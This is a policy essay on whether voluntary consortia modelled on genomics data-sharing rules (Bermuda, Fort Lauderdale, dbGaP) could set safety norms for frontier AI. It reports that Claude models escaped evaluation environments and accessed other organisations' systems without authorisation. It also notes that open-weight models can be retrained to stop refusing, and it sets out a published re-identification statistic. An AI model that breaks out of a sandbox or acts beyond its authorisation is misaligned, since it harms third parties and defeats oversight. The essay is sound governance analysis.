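# Can Voluntary Scientific Consortia Set Safety Norms for Frontier AI?

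## What is a voluntary scientific consortium, and what would it do for frontier AI?

A voluntary scientific consortium is a standing group of independent research organisations that agree on shared rules or shared work. No law requires anyone to join. Geneticists built some of the best-known examples, and used them to settle how soon laboratories should make DNA sequences public and what file formats they should use. Could a similar group set rules for frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability? The companies that build these models, known as frontier AI developers, test them for dangerous abilities in their own ways and largely decide for themselves what to disclose.

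The question is now practical because developers have started creating a standards body of their own. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September 2026 that it was working on one with its competitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives a fuller account, based on unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. It reports that the three companies hope to launch their authority by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

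Federal legislation has stalled as well. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar both said their safety talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, has promised to move legislation requiring independent evaluation of the leading companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asks the next leader for a "day-one plan" that supports outside evaluators.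 However, these are positions in a Democratic leadership contest, and President Trump opposes federal AI legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Congress could pass a statute in 2027, but the companies' own body may well exist first.

### Norms, standards and the bodies that write them

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a community expect one another to follow, whether or not it is law. Scientists, for example, credit the earlier work they build on. No law requires this, but reviewers will object if a researcher leaves out a rival's discovery. A technical standard is a written specification, such as a file format or a test procedure, that lets different parties' work fit together or be compared. For example, computers from rival manufacturers can exchange data because they all follow the Internet Protocol, which specifies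 how to address and package it.

People usually need less persuasion to adopt a standard than to follow a norm. A manufacturer that ignores the Internet Protocol makes machines that cannot get online. Following a norm often means giving something up, and someone who quietly breaks it may benefit. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared the governance of nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that consensus on norms was a key theme in all four. Vermeer also judged none of the four a perfect analogue for AI, so any argument from history on this subject calls for caution.

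A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, sometimes with statutory powers. The AI developers have taken as their template the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and is funded by their industry. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The Commission is an example of a legal backstop, a law or regulator that steps in, or credibly threatens to, if an industry's own rules fail. However, FINRA is an odd template for a voluntary scheme, because US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to it.

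### Three meanings of "voluntary"

In its loosest sense, "voluntary" means only that no law requires anyone to join. We can call this *voluntary in law*. It covers both a club that members can quit without consequence and an arrangement that would put them out of business if they left. These cases are so different that it helps to separate them.

An arrangement is *voluntary with a gatekeeper* when joining is optional but some party controls something participants need (grants, publication, insurance, customers) and makes it conditional on following the rule. Many of the best-known cases are of this kind. Medical researchers began to register clinical trials in advance in large numbers after leading journals announced in 2004 that they would not publish unregistered ones, though a US law of 2007 now requires registration for many drug and device trials. The scientists of the Human Genome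 Project, the public effort to read human DNA, agreed among themselves to release sequences within a day, but the agencies that paid for the sequencing could enforce this. American nuclear operators submit to inspections by an institute they set up themselves, and the results affect what they pay for insurance. Where a rule depends on a gatekeeper alone, a holdout, meaning an organisation that stays outside a common rule while its competitors or colleagues follow it, breaks no law but loses access to what the gatekeeper controls or gets it on worse terms.

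An arrangement is *voluntary without consequences* when joining is free and nothing follows from leaving. The accord that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 comes close. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control for frontier models: internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger could matter to a company that dropped out, but nobody has committed to withholding anything from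 it.

The gatekeeper matters a good deal for proposals to copy genomics. In an essay for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Lilian Coral proposes the Human Genome Project as a model for AI and wants Congress to fund a consortium of universities, national laboratories and companies. By Coral's figures, Congress put $3.8 billion into the genome project between 1988 and 2003. A funder on that scale can attach conditions to its money. A public AI consortium could do the same with laboratories that wanted its funding, but it would have much less influence over companies that raise their own.

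### Scientists' bodies and companies' bodies

A scientific consortium is a group of researchers and the organisations that fund them. Its members are rewarded with credit and grants, whereas the members of an industry body are competing firms that earn money from sales. Most frontier AI work happens inside companies, so a consortium without them would have little to govern. But including them would bring in their commercial incentives.

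Disclosure carries different risks for scientists and companies. A geneticist who releases data early risks seeing someone else publish the first paper on it, but colleagues can reduce that risk by custom, for instance by holding back their own papers until the people who produced the data have published. A company that reports a failed safety test may lose customers and give evidence to people who are suing it, and courtesy among colleagues will not make up for that. OpenAI faces a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball notes.

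Testing takes time. Duball also relays a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing and that the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. According to the report, staff had warned about security months before the Hugging Face hack. University groups also cut corners under deadline, but they don't risk a rival launching a product first if they take more care.

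Enforcement differs too. A funder can refuse a scientist's next grant, and a journal can reject the next paper. AI developers get their money from investors and customers and can announce results on their own websites, so anyone who wants to hold them to a rule has to be able to withhold something else they need.

In practice the two types mix. Developers employ many scientists who care what their peers think of them, and government researchers already work with the companies. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, offers to help developers work out best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It says it does not want to mandate requirements. An arrangement like this, with scientists working on the methods and companies supplying the models, looks more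 likely in AI than a close copy of a genome consortium.

### What a consortium could make rules about

A frontier model consists largely of an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The developer doesn't program the model's abilities directly and has to find out afterwards what they are. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. To measure hacking ability, testers might build a mock company network with known flaws, give the model software tools and a fixed number of attempts, and count the systems it breaks into. To test safeguards, they might spend a week trying to get the model to give instructions it should refuse to give.

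Small choices in how a test is set up change its result. A model is more likely to succeed in ten attempts than in one, and it can do more with good tools than without them. Two developers can therefore both report a low risk of hacking and mean different things by it. The tests also carry some danger themselves. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

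Developers use a safety framework to decide how to act on evaluation results. This is a published policy in which a company states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A typical provision might commit the company to stronger security and extra safeguards before release if tests suggest the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. California has required the largest developers to publish such a framework since January 2026, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

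A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. AISI is one, and there are private ones. How independent they are in practice depends on who pays them, how much access the developer allows, and whether they may publish findings the developer dislikes.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are harder to control after release. A company can patch a safeguard on a model it keeps on its own servers, or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Those people can retrain a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and testing after release comes too late to prevent this. Vermeer's comparison also suggests that open-weight models will be difficult to govern, because nonphysical assets have proved far harder to govern than physical ones, and effective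 regimes have tended to concentrate on things that inspectors can see and count.

A consortium might set common rules for which dangers developers test for, how and when they test, and who checks the work. Even the timing is open to dispute. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that developers at first share models voluntarily with a standards body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But AISI sees risks now emerging earlier, during development, and a check in the last month before release would miss those.

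A consortium might also set common rules for what developers report about test results and incidents, to whom, and how soon. These rules need not require public disclosure. Geneticists often use controlled access, giving data only to approved users who accept conditions on its use. A developer could likewise show an alarming result to a regulator or an evaluator without publishing it.

Both tasks involve technical standards and norms. For example, the written procedure for a hacking test is a standard, while the expectation that a developer will run the test before release, even when a competitor is about to launch, is a norm. A committee of engineers can draft the procedure, but the norm is useful only if companies follow it when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

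### How to tell whether a rule worked

A voluntary rule can succeed or fail at three points. First, the organisations that matter have to *adopt* it publicly. Second, they have to *follow* it, even when it is inconvenient, and someone outside those organisations should be able to confirm that they do. Third, the rule has to *change outcomes* from what they would have been without it. Adoption is by far the easiest to establish, since a list of signatures is enough, so people often treat it as evidence of the other two.

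Adoption and compliance do not always match. Companies can sign a promise and neglect it, and states can keep to a rule that never formally took effect. Vermeer lists the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty among the agreements that states signed but that never came into force, yet only North Korea announced a nuclear test in the quarter-century after 1998.

Outcomes are harder to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. President Kennedy predicted that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, and treats the slow spread as an unequivocal success of governance. Governance probably deserves much of the credit, but a forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise, and cost and military alliances also held some countries back. AI will pose the same problem.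 If developers adopt common tests and no disaster follows, the tests may have prevented one, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. Narrower evidence would be more convincing, such as a documented case in which a common test led a company to delay or change a model it was about to release.

Six companies have so far adopted the White House accord. The accord has external auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, so outsiders may have no way to learn whether the companies follow it.

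## How did genome scientists come to share data before publication?

Genome scientists made their best-known rule for sharing data in Bermuda in February 1996. They agreed that laboratories in the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, would put new human DNA sequence online as they produced it, preferably every day. Researchers call this pre-publication release because the data become public before the scientists who produced them publish a paper. At the time, most biologists shared their data when a journal published their results, and some withheld them even then.

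A DNA sequence is the order of chemical units, called bases, along a strand, and the human genome has about three billion of them. The machines of the 1990s could read only a few hundred bases at a time. Software joined overlapping readings into longer stretches, called assemblies, and people then slowly closed the gaps and corrected the errors. Laboratories therefore had a lot of usable but imperfect sequence long before they finished any of it. Most of the argument in Bermuda was about this unfinished sequence.

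### Daily sharing among worm researchers

Genome scientists' habit of sharing data before publication came from research on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which Sydney Brenner began to study in Cambridge in the 1960s. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the habit from there, using interviews, grant applications and meeting transcripts. Worm projects were large and papers came out late, so researchers kept each other informed through workshops and a newsletter called the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. By the late 1980s, about 100 laboratories were working on the worm. Some researchers were reluctant to share, particularly younger scientists who needed papers to get jobs, but showing colleagues unpublished data had become normal.

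In 1983 John Sulston, a biologist in Cambridge, decided to map the worm's DNA, and Robert Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis later joined in. Their map showed where each copied piece of DNA sat on the chromosomes. The two laboratories could put the pieces in order, but they needed the rest of the field to work out which pieces held which genes. Other researchers could do that only with the unfinished map, so sharing it made it better. The two laboratories also deliberately avoided exploiting the data before anyone else could, which gave their colleagues a reason to trust them.

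When the pair moved on to sequencing, they at first released only finished sequence, because unfinished sequence had too many errors. In 1994, better software led them to start giving unfinished sequence to other worm researchers on request. By the end of the year they had decided to post it on their own websites as they produced it, since the public databases did not yet accept it.

Early release helped with quality control, because users could spot mistakes and everyone could see the producers' progress. It also helped with coordination, because laboratories could check what others had sequenced and avoid repeating it. But neither purpose strictly needs daily release. Mouse researchers had just moved to a 30-day interval. Sulston's own centre was posting its unfinished data weekly in January 1996, a month before he asked everyone else to aim for daily release.

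### The fear of gene patents

Worm researchers had little prospect of making money from the genes they studied. But in human genetics, teams could spend up to ten years hunting for a disease gene, knowing that the first to find it would take the credit and perhaps a patent, and many of them hid their data from competitors.

In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, applied for patents on gene fragments that one of its scientists, Craig Venter, had sequenced from the human brain. The fragments were long enough to identify a gene but revealed little about what it did. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) explains that critics feared such patents would block later research, especially research that needed many genes at once. The patent office rejected the first applications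 in 1992, and a new NIH director later abandoned them. By then several companies were filing their own applications.

The drug company Merck had the same worry. It paid for Waterston's laboratory to sequence human gene fragments and release them, usually within 48 hours, so that nobody could restrict their use. By August 1995 Waterston had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck expected to earn more from drugs than from owning raw sequence, so it supported very fast release before the public project adopted it.

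Once a sequence is public, nobody can patent it as a discovery, because an invention has to be new. Someone who later works out what the gene does may still be able to patent a use for it. American law gave inventors a year after publication to file, but most other countries gave them no such grace period. Daily release therefore threatened more valuable patents in Europe and Japan than it did in the United States, which later caused a good deal of trouble.

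### What the scientists agreed in Bermuda

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, organised and largely paid for the 1996 meeting. About 50 people came, including scientists and officials from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan. Sulston and Waterston proposed that everyone release human sequence data the way the two of them already did.

Several delegates objected. One asked why a laboratory couldn't finish a piece first, even if that took another week, when there was already enough "sloppy stuff" in circulation. Another said many people in the room were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist who boycotted the meeting, told Waterston afterwards that nobody should force scientists to release raw data in real time. Olson favoured open data and did not want to patent sequences, but he thought a laboratory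 needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machines were working properly.

Sulston wrote the terms on a whiteboard. Laboratories would automatically release sequence assemblies longer than 1,000 bases on their own websites, "preferably daily", and would send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. The official summary, archived by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that human sequence from the large publicly funded centres "should be freely available and in the public domain". One stated aim was to stop those centres from gaining "a privileged position in the exploitation and control" of the information.

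The summary was less strict than what was written on the whiteboard. It called for release "as soon as possible" and said only that daily release would happen "in some centres". It also acknowledged that legal constraints might make it hard for some centres to implement the principles. These qualifications probably helped the principles survive, because a laboratory that released its data every few weeks could still say it supported them.

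The delegates then voted by a show of hands. Official accounts reported unanimous support, but Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust, who hosted the meeting, remembered dissent, and Olson doubted that even a majority had been in favour. The delegates voted as individuals, and most had no authority to bind the agencies that paid them. Contreras (2010), in *Bermuda's Legacy*, calls the principles a significant achievement of "private ordering", meaning that a community made rules for itself without legislation. That describes the meeting well enough, but it was funding that made the principles an obligation.

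### How the funders enforced it

The NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing, and they could have finished the genome without anyone else. The Trust made the principles a condition of its sequencing grants in 1996. The NIH's genome centre, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997, told its grantees in April 1996 to release data as rapidly as possible. A year later it set a 24-hour deadline for releasing assemblies of 2,000 bases or more, according to a history of its release policies (NHGRI, 2003).

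The NIH had less power over patents. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives American universities and small firms the right to patent what they invent with federal money, so the agency could discourage and monitor applications on raw sequence but could not simply forbid them. Its grantees seem to have complied anyway.

Peer pressure mattered too. The centres met every year to compare what they had promised with what they had produced, and Elbert Branscomb, who ran the US Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called the method "punishment by public humiliation". From 1997, laboratories also reserved regions of the genome on a shared index. Each could claim only about three times as much as it had released in the previous year, so a laboratory that withheld data would soon have had less to sequence.

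Germany's research ministry invited eight drug and chemical firms into a partnership that gave them early access to genome data. German laboratories could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and the firms then had three months of privileged access before the data became public. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome work, and his counterpart at the Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that a programme with such restrictions was not, in effect, part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, a German sequencing leader, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories, but it kept the policy for its other genome laboratories until 2004. Years later, the ministry said it could not trace any patents to the policy.

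Japan's science agency checked finished sequence before making it public, which could delay release by up to six months. After the 1998 meeting, the American and British funders sent Japan a stern letter too, complaining that only one of the four Japanese centres was releasing its unfinished data promptly. The agency never adopted a written policy. It let Yoshiyuki Sakaki, who led the Japanese sequencing effort, follow the Bermuda rule under what he called a "non-written agreement", and two other teams finished their grants under the original terms. The French national sequencing centre followed the rule for its own projects but could not promise the same for work it did with other laboratories. China had to accept daily release to join the project in 1999.

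The threat of exclusion worked because scientists in these countries badly wanted to join the most prestigious project in biology, and the two largest funders didn't need them. Maxson Jones and colleagues think the smaller partners deserved more considerate treatment. The leading AI companies raise their own money, so exclusion would threaten them less.

### How closely the laboratories kept to the rule

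Some Human Genome Project centres released data less often than the project later reported. In *Nature* in 2001, the project stated that it had made sequence available without restriction and updated it daily throughout. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that some centres were releasing data as seldom as once a quarter in 1997, and that technical problems continued into 1998. Some directors never tried to release daily because they considered it unrealistic or unwise, and even the keenest laboratories sometimes fell short. Compliance became easier in 1999, when the project concentrated its human sequencing in the five largest and best-equipped centres.

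The laboratories did much better on the larger purpose. They released nearly all of their human sequence well before publication, and even quarterly release was twice as fast as the six months that American policy had allowed in the early 1990s. They also appear to have avoided patenting raw sequence, though they patented many genes whose function they had worked out, which the principles had never prohibited. The project's leaders sometimes blurred this distinction in public. When President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair endorsed rapid release of raw sequence in March 2000, investors took it as an attack on all gene patents and sold biotechnology shares heavily.

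The daily standard served as a target that led slower laboratories to release their data sooner. That was enough for DNA data because a week's delay seldom hurt anyone. A rule that developers must test models before release would leave less room for late compliance.

### Celera, a rival outside the rule

In May 1998 Venter, who had left the NIH some years earlier, announced a company that would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. Celera Genomics planned to sell access to its database and to patent a limited number of valuable genes. It did not have to follow the Bermuda Principles, but it could use everything the public laboratories released. It promised to release its own data every quarter but never did.

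Celera could have ended the 24-hour release rule. Some people called for an end to federal funding of the public project, and a House committee held a hearing in June 1998 on whether it was still worth paying for. Collins told the committee that quarterly release was not as good as release within 24 hours, and that a company could change its mind about giving data away. Congress continued the funding, and the Wellcome Trust increased its support. Daily release, which had begun as a disputed technical policy, was now one of the main arguments for the project. Waterston later doubted that the principles would have had the same impact without Celera.

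The two sides published draft genomes in February 2001. *Science* let Celera publish its paper while keeping the data on its own website. Academics could use limited amounts of the data for free in non-commercial work, and more if they signed an agreement. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year. The arrangement annoyed many scientists, and in 2003 a committee of the National Academies concluded that companies that publish in journals have the same duty to share data as everyone else.

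Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used the episode to measure how restrictions on data affect later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had first appeared in Celera's draft. Anyone who wanted to make a product from one of these genes needed a licence from Celera until the public project also sequenced that gene, in 2002 or 2003. Williams counted the papers that linked each gene to a disease or other trait, and checked whether laboratories offered a diagnostic test based on it.

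By 2009 the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 per cent were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. These figures overstate the harm, because the public laboratories had first sequenced genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the estimated loss fell to between 20 and 30 per cent.

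Williams also followed the same genes over time. The number of papers on a gene rose in the first year after Celera's rights ended and stayed higher afterwards, which would be hard to explain if scientists had simply found the genes uninteresting. Williams then compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier scientific interest did not predict which came first, so which genes were restricted for the extra year was close to random. Scientists were soon publishing about equally often on both groups, but for years they knew less about what the genes in the second group did, a gap consistent with the permanent loss of one year's research.

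This is strong evidence that even brief restrictions reduced research, probably because outside firms found it hard to agree on licences with Celera. But Williams did not conclude that the world would have been better off without the company. Competition from Celera sped up the public project, and getting the whole genome earlier may have been worth more than the research lost on 6 per cent of the genes. The study compares open data with restricted data, so it does not show whether daily release was better than monthly release.

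Celera's advantage was bound to be temporary because the public laboratories could sequence the same DNA themselves. By 2003 they had covered every gene in Celera's draft. An AI consortium would have a harder time with a developer that kept its test results secret. Outsiders can test a model themselves once it is on sale, but before release they need the developer to give them access.

### Myriad's private database

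Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, withheld its data for much longer. It owned patents on *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, two genes in which certain inherited changes, or variants, greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The patents made it practically the only company that could sell a full test for them in the United States. Reading the genes was easier than interpreting the results. The genes have thousands of known variants, many of them harmless, so a laboratory needs records from many patients and families to tell a woman what her variant means.

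Myriad tested more patients than anyone else and therefore learned the most. It contributed variants to a public database until the mid-2000s, then kept its later findings private. No rule like the Bermuda Principles required it to share them. Those principles covered publicly funded sequencing centres, whereas Myriad sold a medical service and did not need genome grants.

*Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research* notes that in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent DNA sequences in their natural form. Other laboratories began to offer *BRCA* tests almost at once. But the ruling did not make Myriad hand over its database, and a trade secret, unlike a patent, has no expiry date. Doctors and researchers tried to rebuild the information by collecting the reports Myriad had sent to their own patients, removing the names, and putting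 the variants into a free database run by the NIH. This was slow because Myriad's rivals needed results from a very large number of patients, most of whom had gone to Myriad, whereas Celera's rivals had needed two years of sequencing to catch up.

This is the less comforting precedent for AI developers. Records of how people misuse a model, or which safeguards fail, build up with use in much the same way, and competitors cannot reproduce them by buying better equipment.

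### Who gets the credit?

Scientists who accepted open release still wanted to publish the first paper on their own data. Worm researchers mostly relied on good manners to protect that first paper. Human data had far more users, many of whom had never met the scientists who produced it.

The NIH first tried a limited embargo. In December 2000 it told its laboratories to post their raw readings every week, but let them bar others from publishing an analysis of the whole genome first. Anyone could use the data for any other purpose. Researchers began to argue about this restriction in early 2002. Some thought a database with conditions was not really public.

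In January 2003, the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 people together in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to settle how data should be shared before publication. They included producers and users of sequence data, editors and funders. Their report, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), divided the duties among three groups. Producers should release data early and without restrictions. Users should cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing their own analysis. Funders should support the work and the databases that sharing depends on. The attendees applied these duties to "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to create data or materials for other scientists to use.

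NHGRI then proposed to drop its restriction. It admitted that some users would behave badly and called this a "necessary risk" of immediate release. As partial compensation, it encouraged producers to publish a citable description of each project at the start. The big sequencing centres could be generous with their data because they faced little direct competition and their funding did not depend on any single paper. A small laboratory with one valuable data set had more to lose, and the Fort Lauderdale report gave it no remedy if somebody else published first.

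The International HapMap Consortium, which catalogued common patterns of human genetic variation, feared that someone would combine its data with their own, patent the result and shut other users out. It therefore made users accept an online licence before they could see the data. The Sanger Institute's *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004) describes the licence as a defence against others restricting access. But this requirement also kept the data out of freely available databases, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *HapMap genetic data now freely available*. The consortium dropped the licence in December 2004, once it had produced enough data to reduce the risk of such patents.

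Embargoes came back as geneticists began to study large numbers of patients. Under a policy that took effect in 2008, the NIH gave approved researchers access to data from studies linking genetic variants to disease, but asked them not to publish on the data for up to 12 months so that the original team could publish first. A meeting in Toronto in 2009 extended pre-publication release to other kinds of biological data, including protein data. In a statement, participants asked data producers to announce their planned analyses at the outset, and suggested that any period reserved for the producers preferably last no more than a year. A time limit is easier to respect than an open-ended appeal to courtesy, because both sides know when it ends.

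Virus researchers went further and made credit a condition of access. GISAID, a database for influenza genomes, opened in 2008 after Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. GISAID's users must identify themselves and agree to acknowledge the laboratories that supplied the data, to try to collaborate with them, and not to pass the data on to anyone who hasn't accepted the same terms. These terms persuaded many countries to share data they might otherwise have withheld. Chinese scientists used GISAID to share early genomes of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the database eventually held more than 15 million coronavirus genomes.

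The ban on passing data on has the same drawback as the HapMap licence, and in 2021 hundreds of scientists signed a letter urging colleagues to use fully open databases instead. Researchers have also complained that GISAID suspends users' access without a clear explanation or an independent appeal. In March 2023 it temporarily cut off several scientists who had analysed genetic data from the Wuhan market where many early Covid cases occurred. GISAID accused them of breaking its terms, which they denied. The following month *Science* reported serious doubts about who controlled the organisation. Someone has to enforce an access agreement, and GISAID's contributors had little say over who that would be when they signed up. Any body that holds confidential AI test results would have to settle who enforces its agreement before developers handed anything over.

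### Why sharing weakened after the project

Contreras (2010) wrote that rapid pre-publication release had become the norm in genomics. *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell, 2021) described scientists struggling to keep genome data free. By then, repositories around the world held genetic data on tens of millions of people. Journals and funders had adopted rules that should have let anyone use the data behind a published study, but the data were often hard to obtain.

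The data themselves had changed. The Human Genome Project produced a single reference sequence for general use, whereas later studies collected DNA and medical records from large numbers of patients. Cook-Deegan and colleagues point out that privacy and research ethics laws, which differ between countries, limit the release of such data. They also mention the growth of commercial genomics. Companies now hold a lot of genetic data and, like Myriad, can profit from keeping it to themselves.

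Enforcement probably also weakened. The Bermuda Principles had the backing of two dominant funders and a small group of laboratories that met every year. Later projects were spread across many funders and countries, and the Fort Lauderdale report relied on etiquette. A researcher who held back data from a small study did not risk exclusion from a project as desirable as the Human Genome Project.

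Some of the apparent decline in sharing may not be real, because most human geneticists had never worked under the Bermuda rule. The project changed the behaviour of its own laboratories, and some large consortia copied it. But Maxson Jones and colleagues note that the hoarding of data common among gene hunters around 1990 persisted into the 2000s and beyond. In 2016 it was still enough of a problem for Vice President Joe Biden to make data sharing a central aim of a national cancer programme.

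## How did genomics protect privacy and agree on technical standards?

Nobody could use the Human Genome Project's reference sequence to look up a patient. Later projects collected patients' DNA and medical records, so releasing their data to everyone could expose those patients.

Many of these projects were genome-wide association studies, which compare people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where a single base commonly differs between people. If one version is more common among patients, it may lie near a gene that contributes to the disease.

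In 2006 the NIH set up the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) to hold the results. The database has two tiers, according to Cook-Deegan and colleagues. Anyone can read the public tier, which at first included how common each variant was among the patients as a group. Researchers have to apply to see the other tier, which holds the records of individual people. The NIH assumed that an average over many people would conceal each of them.

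### How an average can reveal a person

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that this assumption was wrong. The paper addressed the forensic problem of telling whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample that many people have touched, but the published averages of a medical study are much the same kind of mixture.

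Their test needs the person's own variants, the study's published frequencies, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. Suppose that at one site 40 per cent of the reference population's DNA copies have the base A, compared with 41 per cent in the study. Everyone has two copies. Someone with A on both has a personal frequency of 100 per cent, which is slightly closer to the study. Someone with no A is slightly closer to the reference population. The score for each site is

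D = |person − reference| − |person − study|

which gives 0.60 − 0.59 = +0.01 for the first person and −0.01 for the second.

A single site proves nothing. In a study of 1,000 people, each participant moves the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and chance moves it by far more. But participants always pull the average towards themselves, whereas the positive and negative scores of a non-participant tend to cancel out. Homer and colleagues therefore combined the scores from all the sites:

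T = mean(D) ÷ (SD(D) ÷ √s)

Here SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary, and s is the number of sites. The divisor shrinks as s grows, so a tiny but consistent pull becomes unmistakable over enough sites.

In simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 sites were enough to detect someone who had contributed between a tenth and a thousandth of the DNA in a mixture. The team then mixed real DNA in the laboratory, in some cases from more than 200 people. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified all the contributors the team looked for and gave no false positives. It also worked with the DNA of a contributor's mother or father.

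An attacker must already have the target's genetic data, which limits the danger. But if the published frequencies come from a group of patients, anyone who can tell that a person is in that group learns that person's diagnosis.

The NIH responded within weeks of learning about the result. In late August 2008, around the time the paper came out, it took the group frequencies off its public pages and made researchers apply for them, as they already did for individual records. The Wellcome Trust also withdrew such data. In 2018 the NIH made most of the frequencies public again because it had come to think the risk was small and the data were useful. It kept the restriction for studies that the submitting institutions considered sensitive. Under the emergency rule, researchers had spent ten years having to apply for data that mostly posed little risk.

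### What a researcher has to do to get the data

To request data, an applicant describes the planned research, and an official at their institution co-signs the request. A data access committee then decides. *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices of data access committees* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) explains that these committees are usually independent of the scientists who collected the data. At the NIH, they mainly check whether the proposed use matches what the participants agreed to. For example, a drug company cannot have data from participants who did not consent to sharing with for-profit companies.

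Successful applicants promise to use the data only for the approved project, not to try to identify anyone, to meet minimum security requirements, and to report a breach within 24 hours. They have to reapply every year. If they break the terms, the NIH can suspend their access or make them agree to a plan to fix the problem.

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Human Genomic Data* (2025) that researchers made about 47,200 requests for restricted data in fiscal year 2023 and that the committees approved roughly 78 per cent. Between July 2018 and May 2024, the NIH confirmed 40 violations. GAO treats ten as minor, because the researchers had only failed to cite the database in a paper. The rest included seven projects that went beyond the approved research and seven security breaches, such as compromised servers. The NIH imposed penalties in eight cases and was still investigating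 nine in September 2024. It often imposed no penalty if researchers had found the problem themselves and corrected it quickly, which makes sense because it relied partly on self-reports.

The count of forty violations in almost six years is weak evidence of good compliance because the NIH did little monitoring. It inspected a laboratory's security only if it already suspected an incident. Institutions that submitted data certified their own compliance with the requirements. GAO concluded that the agency could be missing violations that nobody reported.

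The NIH's All of Us programme, which is collecting DNA and health records from more than a million Americans, depends less on promises. Researchers have to analyse the data on the programme's own computing platform and cannot remove them from it. The platform raises an alert if someone moves a large amount of data, and staff do random audits. Even so, the health department's inspector general recommended tighter limits on who could see detailed participant data in *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity of the All of Us Research Program*.

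### From a deposit rule to a security rule

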